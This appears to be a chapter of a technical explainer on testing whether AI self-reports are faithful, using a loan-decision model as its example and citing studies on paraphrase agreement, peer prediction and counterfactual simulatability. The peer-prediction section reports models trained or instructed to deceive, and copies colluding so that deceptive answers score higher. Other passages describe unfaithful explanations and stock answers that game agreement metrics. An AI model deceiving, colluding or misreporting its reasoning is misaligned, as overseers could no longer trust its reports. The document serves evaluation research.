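A model may give a reason that fits its decision but give a different one when asked again. In the bank's second test, the testers keep the application and the decision the same, reword the request for a report, and measure how much the factors named in the reports overlap. If one report cites only the postcode and another only the debts, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete.

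### Running the test

The testers first write roughly six requests that mean the same thing. "Why did you refuse this application?" and "Which facts in the file led you to refuse it?" are close enough in meaning. "Which debts led you to refuse it?" suggests that debts were the reason. "What should the applicant change?" asks for advice, so a faithful reporter could reasonably leave out the postcode. Someone who has not seen any of the model's reports should check the list.

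Each request needs its own context, because a model that can see its previous report may repeat it. A new conversation would lose the latent vectors, so the testers should save the model's state right after the decision and make each request to a separate copy. If they can't save the state, they can rerun the application for each wording, as long as every run repeats the same latent steps.

A person or another model then reduces each report to the set of factors it names, such as {postcode} or {debt, income}. This coder should not know which wording produced the report, and should leave out factors that the report mentions only to dismiss, as in "the postcode made no difference". The agreement between two reports $R$ and $R'$ is the number of factors they share divided by the number of different factors they name between them:

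$$a(R, R') = \frac{|R \cap R'|}{|R \cup R'|}$$

Suppose three wordings produce {debt}, {debt} and {debt, income} for one applicant. The two identical reports agree completely and the other two pairs agree by half, so the average is 0.67. Averaging over all $N$ applicants gives the reporter's paraphrase agreement:

$$A_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname*{mean}_{w < w'} \, a(R_{iw}, R_{iw'})$$

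Here $R_{iw}$ is the report on applicant $i$ in reply to wording $w$. Six wordings give 15 pairs for each applicant.

Reports also vary by chance when the wording stays the same. To measure this, the testers give one of the requests to six copies of the model and compute the agreement among the replies. If a reporter's agreement is 0.92 with one wording repeated and 0.88 across wordings, the total disagreement across wordings is 0.12, of which chance accounts for 0.08 and rewording for 0.04. Turning off the randomness would raise the 0.92 to 1 but hide how close the model was to giving a different reason.

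*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the same comparison with ordinary open-ended queries. The researchers wrote 30 queries in five versions each, generated 20 responses per prompt with 42 models, and measured how similar the responses were in meaning. The average similarity was 0.821 for responses to the same prompt and 0.781 across paraphrases, so rewording made little difference. The queries did not ask models to report their own reasoning, and such reports could be more sensitive to rewording.

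### Why raw agreement misleads

The easiest way for a model to get high paraphrase agreement is to say the same thing about every case, and some numeric self-reports come close to this. Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, asked a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive it was, from 0 to 9, at each of ten turns in 40 conversations. When the model always gave its most probable digit, it used only 1.1 to 3.9 different values on average, depending on the state. For impulsivity, it gave the same number in all 40 conversations at most turns. Repeating that question would produce perfect agreement without revealing anything about a particular conversation.

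The model did have more to report. Martorell weighted each digit by the probability the model gave it:

$$E[\text{rating}] = \sum_{i=0}^{9} i \cdot P(i)$$

These averages had rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.76 with readings that Martorell took from the model's hidden states. Pushing the hidden states toward happiness, for example, also raised the happiness rating. So although a report that never changes is useless to a reader, it doesn't prove that the model lacks relevant information.

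Chance also inflates agreement when there are few possible reasons. If there are only two possible reasons for a refusal, a reporter that picks one at random with equal probability for each report will agree with itself half the time. The coder can raise agreement further by using broad categories. If "debt", "income" and "savings" all count as "finances", two quite different accounts of a refusal will match.

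### Scoring reports against one another

Researchers who pay people for opinions or reviews have a similar problem, because they want honest answers but nobody can check them. One solution is peer prediction, which scores each person's answer by how well it predicts other people's answers. Honest answers have a common cause, the truth, so they should help predict one another.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question. In each round, one model's answer $A_s$ is the source and another's, $A_t$, is the target. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of the target before and after it sees the source, and the source earns

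$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

The source scores 0.47 if its answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.5 to 0.8, and −0.69 if its answer lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.25. The procedure doesn't use the correct answer to compute either score.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, under this rule, no model can score higher by lying if all the others are honest, and no other stable arrangement gives higher scores. The proof assumes that all the models have the same expectations about how answers relate to each other. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive and then retrained it on peer prediction scores from an expert model with only 135 million parameters. The larger model regained most of the accuracy it had lost.

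The simplest kind of peer prediction rewards agreement, so if everyone gives the same stock answer, everyone scores perfectly. The logarithmic rule offers some protection because it rewards only improvements on the expert's first estimate. If the expert already gives the stock answer a probability of 0.95 and the source raises that to 0.96, the source scores just 0.01. But the rule still rewards a stock answer if the expert initially gave it a low probability.

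Qiu and colleagues note that their theorems cover a model that deceives alone, but not groups that collude. They tested four copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, instructing some to deceive, and used a 7-billion-parameter model as the expert. Deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when one copy was deceptive, but better when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still mostly scored better, though results were mixed when three copies were deceptive.

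This matters a lot for self-reports, because all the reports in the paraphrase test come from one model. If the model gives a false reason in reply to one wording, it will probably give the same one in reply to most of the others. The usual situation for self-reports is then the one Qiu and colleagues treat as an awkward special case.

### Subtracting the agreement between cases

Multi-task peer prediction, which uses answers to several questions at once, can fix the flaw. It measures how often two people's answers agree on the same question and subtracts how often they agree on different questions. Someone who always gives the stock answer agrees with others just as often on different questions as on the same one, so their score is zero.

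Applying this repair to a model's reports of its own reasoning is an adaptation made here. The theorems about honesty do not carry over, since they concern separate participants who adjust their answers to the score, whereas the paraphrase test puts every request to one model that nobody has trained on the score. The adaptation keeps only the statistical idea that agreement should count when it exceeds what the reporter would achieve without regard to the case:

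$$A_{\text{between}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j,\; w \neq w'} a(R_{iw}, R_{jw'}), \qquad A_{\text{corrected}} = A_{\text{within}} - A_{\text{between}}$$

Both averages use pairs with different wordings, so the only difference between them is whether the two reports concern the same applicant.

Suppose the testers try this with three reporters on refused applicants, about half of them from listed postcodes. The stock reporter always gives "debts too high" as the reason and sometimes adds a remark about income. The file-based reporter searches each application for a plausible reason, such as a short time in the current job or a missed payment. The faithful reporter reports what decided the case.

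| Reporter | Same applicant, different wordings | Different applicants | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| File-based | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Faithful | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The stock reporter scores highest on raw agreement and the faithful reporter lowest. The faithful reporter loses points on applicants with high debts, where it sometimes names the debts, sometimes the income and sometimes both. The model compares debts with income, so all of these reports are true, though some are incomplete, but the coder counts them as different.

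The correction removes only the agreement that all cases share. It therefore exposes the stock reporter, whose reports hardly depend on the applicant, but not the file-based reporter. Faithful reports on one applicant agree because they all come from the process that made the decision, and the file-based reporter's inventions agree because they all come from the same file.

The testers also shouldn't read anything into the gap between 0.45 and 0.48. If a reporter's score varies across applicants with a standard deviation of 0.2, then 100 applicants give a standard error of 0.02 for each reporter and about 0.03 for the difference between two, which is as large as the gap. Collecting more pairs from the same applicants wouldn't help much, since those pairs reuse the same reports. The order also depends on the formula. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between raters, divides the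 corrected figure by its maximum possible value, which here is one minus the agreement between applicants. This gives the stock reporter 0.40, the file-based reporter 0.82 and the faithful reporter 0.80.

The testers should also limit comparisons to applicants who got the same decision. Suppose they mixed equal numbers of approvals and refusals, and a reporter looked only at the decision, giving "debts too high" for every refusal and "debts low enough" for every approval. If the coder recorded these as different factors, the reports would always agree on the same applicant and agree half the time on different ones. The reporter would score 0.5, more than the faithful reporter.

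The correction can also penalise a faithful reporter if the model nearly always has the same reason. Let $q$ be the share of refusals that the postcode decided, and suppose a reporter always names the one true reason. Its reports on the same applicant agree completely, and its corrected score is

$$1 - \big(q^2 + (1-q)^2\big) = 2q(1-q)$$

This value is 0.5 when the postcode decided half the refusals, but 0.095 when it decided 5 per cent of them. A low corrected score may therefore come from a stock reporter or from a faithful reporter of a model with one dominant rule. Testing varied applicants makes the second explanation less likely, but testers who don't know the rule can only guess how the applicants should vary.

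### How stable self-reports are

Studies of self-report stability have mostly asked about feelings or experiences, in models that answer immediately or reason in text. They show what can change a self-report, but testers can't use them to predict how closely a latent reasoner's reports will agree.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, measured how much a model's answers vary when the wording of the question stays the same. They asked Google's Gemini 12 questions 30 times each, each time in a new conversation. Four questions were about the model's own experience and followed a prompt to focus on its own processing. Four were open philosophical questions, such as whether free will exists, and four had checkable answers. A language model reduced each reply to its core claim. Balani and Panda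 defined a question's instability as one minus the average similarity of all 435 pairs of claims.

| Type of question | Average instability | Range over four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Own experience | 0.343 | 0.295–0.384 |
| Philosophy | 0.192 | 0.181–0.197 |
| Checkable answer | 0.105 | 0.063–0.187 |

The model's claims about itself varied most. Comparing them with its answers to philosophical questions is useful because no one can check either. However, only the questions about experience came after the extra prompt, which may have caused some of the variation.

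The measure also picks up differences that are not disagreements. Gemini gave the right answer all 30 times it was asked whether some code was correct, yet the instability for that question was 0.187, slightly higher than the 0.181 for free will. This may be because Balani and Panda included the method as well as the conclusion in the core claims for checkable questions. For the loan model, comparing the factors that reports name should be more reliable than measuring how similar their text is.

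In other experiments, researchers kept the request the same and changed the words around it. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) had four commercial models submit data to a system that rejected every submission with a new error. With each action, the models rated their "aversiveness" from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could also use a tool that was described as clearing internal caches and returning the system to a neutral state but actually did nothing.

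After the models used the tool with the soothing description, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, even though none of the runs succeeded. The drop ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1, whose ratings started low, to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect on every model and none on Claude Opus 4.5. The soothing description seems to account for most of the drop, since ratings still fell by 1.29 points when Szeider kept it but made the tool's reply neutral. Telling the models to ignore soothing language and rate only progress on the task failed to suppress the effect in two of the four.

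These ratings did not track progress on the task, but they were not necessarily false. Szeider accepts that the soothing words could have changed some internal state that the models then reported correctly. The loan testers can avoid this ambiguity because they ask about a decision already made. They could put the heading "Debt review" above some requests and "Location review" above others. A heading added after the decision can't have influenced it, so if the stated reasons change with the heading, the reporter must be getting them partly from the request.

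Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, presented at ICML 2026, Konrad altered the activations of three open models and asked for counterfactual reports about states resembling emotions. When the demonstrations in the prompt came from a different intervention than the one in the question, the reports moved towards the answers for that other intervention. Explicitly tying the question to the right mechanism reduced this shift. Konrad recommends checking that reports stay the same in different prompt environments, with the intervention fixed, before treating accurate reports as evidence that a model has its own mechanism for reporting. The bank's testers should therefore not show the loan model sample explanations before asking for its own.

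Asking a model about its state can change that state. Martorell used only one wording for each state, so the study doesn't measure sensitivity to rewording. But a later version of the study, covering eight models, compared hidden-state readings taken just after a rating question with readings from the next turn of the conversation without the question. For the typical model and state, the readings varied only a fifth as much after the question. A request for a report can't alter latent steps that are already over, but it may affect what the model retrieves from them, and the effect may depend on the wording.

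### What low and high agreement mean

Disagreement counts against a set of reports once the testers have ruled out harmless causes. The wordings may not have meant the same thing, the coder may have made mistakes, or the model may have gone through different latent steps on different runs. Reports can also disagree because each is true but incomplete, like the ones that mention only the debts or only the income. The testers can make this less likely by asking for every factor that affected the decision, in order of importance.

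The remaining differences may be real contradictions. If one report says that the postcode alone decided the case and another says that it played no part, they can't both be right about the same run. Suppose five of eight reports on an applicant give the debts as the only reason and the other three give only the postcode. At most five can be right. The testers can average the share of the most common account over all applicants to get an upper limit on how often the reporter is right, without knowing the true reason in any case. If that limit is low, the bank's staff can't rely on a single report, however convincing it is.

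High agreement sets no lower limit on how faithful the reports are. Even after the correction, it shows only that the reports depend on the case in a repeatable way. A personality questionnaire, similarly, can give a model stable scores that don't predict its behaviour. Testers with access to the latent vectors can learn a little more by swapping in another refused applicant's latent steps, as in the preparatory check, and measuring how well the new reports agree with the old ones. If the file-based reporter's agreement is 0.90 normally and 0.89 after the swap, its reports depend very little on the latent steps. A large drop would be more encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the reports are faithful, since the vectors may contain a copy of the file.

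Testers without that access might look for applicants whose files are nearly identical, such as B and D, who differ only in postcode. The faithful reporter gives different reasons for the two refusals, while a reporter that reads only the finances cites the debts both times. But if the model ignored postcodes, citing the debts both times would be correct. The testers can't tell from the reports whether the model uses postcodes, so they have to change D's postcode, or A's, and see whether the model's decision changes.

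## Predicting the model's answers to changed inputs

In the bank's third test, the testers change an application and run the model again. An observer who hasn't seen the new decision tries to predict it from the model's report on the original application. A report has high counterfactual simulatability if it helps observers predict such decisions correctly.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues developed the test for explanations in ordinary language in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. An observer who relies on that explanation will expect the model to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" If the model answers no, it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the observer. The test checks whether the model's answers are consistent with its explanation, regardless of whether either is true.

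Earlier studies often had observers predict the answer to the original question. An explanation usually reveals that answer, so a correct prediction proves little about the explanation. With a new question, the observer has to apply the explanation to a case it was not written for.

### The procedure

Chen and colleagues' version has four steps:

1. The target model answers a question and explains its answer.
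2. A language model reads the question and the explanation, and writes related questions that the explanation might settle.
3. An observer reads the original question, answer and explanation. For each new question, the observer either predicts the target model's answer or decides that the explanation doesn't settle it.
4. The target model answers the new questions, and the testers count the correct predictions.

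The third step is the hardest to standardise. In one case, a model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. The new question was "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some people thought they could predict the answer because the explanation suggests comparing lifespans, while others thought they couldn't because it gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

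Chen and colleagues therefore told observers to predict an answer only if the explanation, together with common sense, entails one. For example, "Omnivores can use chopsticks" entails a yes to "Can pigs use chopsticks?" because pigs are omnivores, but "Omnivores can eat meat" doesn't entail an answer. Observers had to follow the explanation even where it was false, and use their own knowledge only to fill gaps.

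This rule can count an answer as an error even when it is consistent with the model's explanation. For example, a model that believed pigs were not omnivores could answer that pigs can't use chopsticks without contradicting its explanation. Chen and colleagues accept this because checking the model's beliefs about every new question would take too long.

### Precision and generality

Let $C$ be the set of changed inputs written for a report $e$. For each changed input $x'$, the observer's prediction is $h_e(x')$ and the target model's actual answer is $o_{x'}$. The smaller set $C^*$ contains only the inputs for which the observer makes a prediction. Simulation precision is the share of those predictions that are correct:

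$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\big[h_e(x') = o_{x'}\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the prediction matches the model's answer and 0 if it doesn't.

Simulation generality measures how varied the inputs in $C^*$ are. It is one minus the average similarity $\alpha$ between two of them:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''} \alpha(x', x'')$$

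The overlap formula from the paraphrase test can measure similarity if it compares words instead of factors and ignores common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 0.33. If they were the only two questions in $C^*$, generality would be 0.67.

An explanation that applies to a wider range of questions should get a higher generality score. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" settles more questions than "Muslims do not consume pork". The score also depends on how the questions are compared. Chen and colleagues' main set of yes-or-no questions had a generality of 0.66 when they compared the questions' words and 0.30 when they compared the questions' vector representations, so only scores from the same measure are comparable.

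### What the original study found

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two leading models in 2023, on two tasks. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. In the other, Stanford Human Preference (SHP), the model picks the more helpful of two replies to an online post. Each model explained its answer either before giving it, in a chain of thought, or afterwards. The table gives the precision of the explanations in per cent.

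| Model | Explanation | StrategyQA | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | before the answer | 77.3 | 86.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | after the answer | 76.8 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4 | before the answer | 81.1 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4 | after the answer | 83.9 | 91.5 |

The average was about 80 per cent on StrategyQA, where random guessing would give 50. In the Casablanca case, GPT-4 answered that a BLT would be hard to find because people in a Muslim-majority country don't commonly eat pork, but it answered no when asked whether pork belly was hard to find there.

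Writing the explanation before the answer gave no clear advantage over writing it after. This is mildly encouraging for latent reasoning, where the report usually comes after the answer, but both models were explaining answers they had given in text.

To check that precision could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues forced the model to explain the wrong answer to StrategyQA questions it had answered correctly. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent. The test can detect a very bad explanation, but so could a judge who compared the explanation with the model's real answer. The loan testers have a harder problem, because "debts too high" and "postcode" both support a refusal and that comparison cannot separate them.

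Precision was almost unrelated to plausibility. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how convincing the explanations were and compared the ratings with precision across the four explanations of each answer. The average correlation was 0.012, or 0.021 using ranks, while the raters' scores correlated with one another at about 0.38. Training a model to produce explanations that people like may therefore do little to make the explanations predictive. Still, each StrategyQA explanation was tested on only ten new questions, and observers could make predictions for about six of them. Precision scores based on so few predictions are noisy, so the study could have missed a modest correlation.

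The choice of observer matters too. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human observers on StrategyQA about as well as those observers agreed with one another, with kappas of 0.49 and 0.50. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found weaker agreement on the same dataset. Their model judge and their 28 participants made the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60 per cent of the time. Part of the difference may be that their participants had to guess even when they had no idea, whereas Chen and colleagues' observers had passed a qualifying exam and could decline to predict. If the bank's testers want to use a model as the observer, they should first compare its predictions with people's on a sample of applications.

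### Choosing the changed inputs

A report's score can depend on which changes the testers try. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways earlier studies chose these changes badly.

Most studies altered one feature at a time, which can miss how features work together. For example, Applicant D has both a listed postcode and high debts. The model still refuses D if the testers change only one of these, but approves D if they change both. Testers who changed only one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

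Other studies changed inputs in unnatural ways, by inserting random words or letting a language model edit freely. When Mayne and colleagues applied one existing method to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent records. A model's answer about an impossible patient may reveal little about how it answers for real ones.

The third mistake is to change the input so much that the observer needs knowledge the report doesn't contain. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen and colleagues' work in which a model reasons that a bee hummingbird weighs about 2 grams and a pea about 1 gram, so the bird could not balance a scale with a pea on it. The new question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. To predict the answer, the observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. If the model uses the wrong weight, the prediction will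 fail even if the model did compare weights as it reported.

Mayne and colleagues avoided these problems by using real records. They took seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and for most of them paired each case with another that differed in at most two features. They also made sure the paired cases had a mix of correct answers. The bank could do the same with its old applications. Another option, used in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), is to keep the background text the same and change only the question, so the edit can't make the background incoherent.

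Real records can also help the bank test factors that the explanation leaves out. In Chen and colleagues' procedure, the model that writes the new questions has read the explanation. If the explanation says "the debts were too high", the model will vary the debts but may never vary the postcode, so the test could miss a factor that the explanation omitted. Pairs of real applications will include different postcodes whatever the explanation mentions.

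In a moral dilemma from Mayne and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve and kill the men. An observer relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

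Testers can also deliberately choose inputs on which the model's behaviour surprises an observer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a training method that uses such inputs, on which the observer has to rely on the model's stated reasoning. This test is demanding, but its score does not show how often a report would mislead someone about ordinary cases.

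Hong and Roth found that how accurately participants predicted GPT-4's answers varied greatly with the type of change. Some of the new questions swapped a quantifier, such as "all" for "some". Others changed an assumption, for example by asking whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan if the sea were 4,000 metres higher. Given GPT-4's explanations, participants predicted its answers correctly 84 per cent of the time for changed quantifiers and 40 per cent of the time for changed assumptions. Some participants complained that the explanation didn't address the condition that had changed. An average over both types would depend mostly on how many questions of each type the testers had included.

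### How a vague report escapes

Precision leaves out the inputs that a report doesn't settle, so a reporter can avoid mistakes by committing to very little. Suppose the model refuses applicant A, who has a listed postcode, an income of 40,000 and debts of 10,000. The testers make eight changes to A and give an observer one of three reports on the refusal. A dash means the observer can't predict the decision.

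| Change to A | Decision | "I refuse everyone from this postcode" | "The debts were too high for the income" | "The application was not strong enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted postcode | approve | – | refuse | – |
| Unlisted postcode, debts of 24,000 | refuse | – | refuse | – |
| Debts of 5,000 | refuse | refuse | – | – |
| No debts | refuse | refuse | approve | – |
| Debts of 24,000 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
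| Income of 80,000 | refuse | refuse | – | – |
| Income of 20,000 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Another listed postcode | refuse | – | refuse | – |

The postcode report leads to five predictions, all correct. The debt report leads to six, four of them correct, so its precision is 67 per cent. The vague report supports a prediction only when A's finances get clearly worse. It leads to two, both correct, so its precision is 100 per cent, the same as the postcode report's.

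The testers can expose the vague report by also publishing its coverage, the share of changed inputs for which the observer made a prediction:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C^*|}{|C|}$$

Coverage is 63 per cent for the postcode report, 75 per cent for the debt report and 25 per cent for the vague one. Multiplying coverage by precision gives the share of all changed inputs that the observer predicted correctly, which is 63, 50 and 25 per cent respectively.

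This combined figure is useful, but it counts an answer of "I can't tell" as a mistake. The postcode report loses points because it doesn't mention other postcodes, although nobody asked about them. Publishing coverage and precision separately is therefore better. Generality doesn't replace coverage, because it measures only how much the predictable inputs differ from one another. If only two inputs out of a hundred were predictable, but those two were very different, generality would be high and coverage would be 2 per cent.

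In Chen and colleagues' study, observers could make predictions for 58.7 per cent of the new StrategyQA questions and 78.5 per cent of the new SHP questions. Multiplying these shares by average precision gives correct predictions of the model's answers for roughly 47 and 70 per cent of all the new questions, respectively.

Hong and Roth report coverage and precision side by side. The table shows, as percentages, how well a GPT-4.1 judge predicted GPT-4's answers after reading GPT-4's chain of thought.

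| New questions | Coverage | Precision | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4 | 91.9 | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| Original with supporting facts added | 96.7 | 86.0 | 83.2 |
| Original with a changed quantifier | 66.1 | 85.3 | 56.3 |

Precision hardly varies, so precision alone would not show how much less often the judge could make a prediction when a quantifier changed. But high coverage isn't always due to the report. With supporting facts added, the judge made predictions for 96.3 per cent of the questions even without an explanation. This is one reason to compare each score with a run in which the observer sees no report.

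However, pushing a reporter to be specific can backfire. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that models trained to explain their behaviour made confident, specific claims about what would change it, but these claims were often wrong. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones. Higher coverage is an improvement only if precision does not fall.

### When the answer is free text

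The loan model prints one of two words, so the testers can easily tell whether a prediction was right. If it wrote a letter to each applicant instead, an observer could hardly predict the exact wording. They might reasonably predict that the letter would mention debts, but thousands of different letters would fit that prediction.

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, get around this by splitting each explanation into small units, such as "include the key event" and "include a quotation". If all the units apply to a new input, the observer expects all of them to appear in the output. Precision is then the share of units that do appear:

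$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{units found in the new output}}{\text{units in the explanation}}$$

They tried this on summaries of news articles and answers to medical questions. For medical questions, they had to separate the patient's details, which should appear in the new question, from the suggestions, which should appear in the new answer. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the outputs, the explanations and the new inputs, and split the explanations into units. Student annotators then checked the results.

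| Task | Explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | before the output | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | after the output | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | before the output | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | after the output | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models can explain a skill, such as summarising, better than they can explain advice that depends on detailed knowledge. A small addition to a medical question can change the whole answer. For example, a model might advise someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but tell them to stop taking a new high-caffeine supplement if they mention one. A larger comparison, with GPT-4 Turbo as annotator, found a similar gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Their precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for summaries and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medical advice.

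The procedure itself also worked less well for medical advice. GPT-4 Turbo correctly split 96 per cent of the news explanations but only 57 per cent of the medical ones. All the units applied to 74 of the 76 new articles, but to only 52 of the 90 new medical questions. Limpijankit and colleagues checked the scoring by generating outputs from prompts that included the original explanation, and these outputs scored a perfect 1.00. They therefore attribute the low medical scores to the model's behaviour, but conclude that their framework suits medical advice less well.

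The high scores for news also call for some caution. The prompt told the model to keep its explanations abstract and not too specific. Almost any competent summary includes the key event, so an explanation that the model includes the key event will score well even if it has little to do with how the model chose its content. The vague loan report had the same advantage, but measuring coverage doesn't reveal it here because the explanation applies to nearly every article.

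Chen and colleagues instead suggest having the observer pick the model's real output from among several fakes. The fakes have to differ from the real output on the point the explanation makes. If a model claims to prioritize names, for example, the fakes should leave names out. An explanation that fits every candidate would then not help the observer. Mayne and colleagues still describe free text as an open problem for their own measure, so testers of a latent reasoner should start with tasks that have a few fixed answers.

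### Applying the test to latent reasoning

None of these studies tested a model that reasons in hidden vectors. But the procedure needs only the model's inputs, reports and answers, so testers can apply it to such a model without access to the vectors.

Results for small latent models suggest that the test could expose a plausible report that describes the textbook method instead of the model's own. Jin and colleagues edited logic questions in ways that should have switched the answer, but Coconut switched its answer after only 16.6 per cent of the edits and CODI after 3.8 per cent. Suppose the models had explained their original answers by claiming to follow the chain of statements. An observer who believed them would have predicted a switch after every edit, so the reports' precision would have equalled these percentages.

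Like Madsen and colleagues' check, the test can't distinguish two processes that always give the same answers. A model that computes 25 × 12 by working out 4 × 25 and tripling the result might claim to have used the schoolbook method. An observer who believes the claim will correctly predict the model's answer to 25 × 16, and to any other multiplication that the model gets right. The report therefore gets a perfect precision score even though it misdescribes the calculation.

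Testing with changed inputs also can't confirm details about the hidden steps. If the loan model reports that it checked the postcode in its second latent step, only the postcode claim helps the observer predict the model's answers. Replacing "second" with "fifth" would leave every prediction the same, and therefore every score. Each changed application also starts a new run with its own latent steps, so a correct prediction is evidence of how the model generally treats such applications, and only indirect evidence of what happened in the run that the report describes.

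## Measuring how much the report adds to the prediction

Suppose an observer reads the loan model's reports and correctly predicts 74 of its decisions on 100 changed applications. Another observer, who knows the original decisions and roughly how banks lend, might get 70 right without reading the reports. In that case, reading the reports would add only four correct predictions. Precision and generality don't measure this difference, because testers calculate both from the predictions of observers who have read the reports.

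The testers therefore need two predictions for each changed application. The observer first makes a prediction from the original application, the model's decision and the changed application, then reads the report and predicts again. Researchers call the rise in accuracy the simulatability gain.

### Normalized simulatability gain

The same rise can mean different things. A report that takes an observer from 50 to 60 per cent corrects a fifth of the observer's mistakes, while one that takes an observer from 90 to 100 per cent corrects all of them. Mayne and colleagues allow for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

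$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the observer's mistakes that the report removes, after subtracting any new mistakes it causes. It is 1 if the observer predicts perfectly with the report and 0 if the report makes no difference. It is negative if the observer makes more mistakes with the report than without it.

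The observer has to see the original decision before making the first prediction, or the report will get credit for revealing that decision. Mayne and colleagues tried a comparison in which the observers at first saw only the changed question. Qwen 3 0.6B's explanations then seemed to help most, although the model had the lowest score under the normal comparison. It gave the same answer to almost every question in a dataset, so observers could learn a lot from seeing one of its answers.

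Suppose the loan testers calculate NSG on 100 changed applications, 20 with only the postcode changed and 80 with the finances changed. The table shows how many decisions the observer predicts correctly.

| What the observer reads | 80 changes to the finances | 20 changes to the postcode | All 100 | NSG | NSG without the postcode changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 66 | 4 | 70 | – | – |
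| Unfaithful report | 72 | 2 | 74 | 13% | 43% |
| Faithful report | 72 | 18 | 90 | 67% | 43% |

The unfaithful report's NSG is (0.74 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 13 per cent, and the faithful report's is (0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 67 per cent. Both reports help equally with changes to the finances, because the model does compare debts with income when the postcode is unlisted. The scores differ because of the postcode changes. Without a report, the observer mostly assumes that the postcode doesn't matter. The faithful report corrects this assumption, while the unfaithful one leads the observer to abandon two correct guesses.

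If the testers left out the postcode changes, both reports would score (72 − 66) / (80 − 66), or 43 per cent. The unfaithful reporter's score would more than triple, and the scores alone would not show the problem. Publishing NSG separately for each kind of change helps. On the 20 postcode changes alone, the unfaithful report scores −12.5 per cent and the faithful one 87.5 per cent.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

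Mayne and colleagues developed NSG partly because an older test had stopped working. In that test, researchers added a misleading hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model followed the hint without mentioning it. In a summary on the discussion site LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues note that newer models rarely follow such hints and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. NSG needs only related inputs on which the model's answers are hard to predict, so it doesn't depend on tricking the model.

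They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of original and changed questions, 1,000 from each of their seven datasets. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice, with the answer and explanation in random order. Five observer models then predicted that model's answer to the changed question, with and without the explanation.

The table gives average results as percentages. The last column is the share of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. The paper lists this share for ten of the models.

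| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 66.2 | 71.5 | 15.8 | – |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.3 | 76.7 | 24.2 | – |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2 | 80.3 | 29.2 | – |
| Qwen 3 14B | 72.9 | 82.1 | 33.9 | – |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
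| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.6 | 81.2 | 33.7 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
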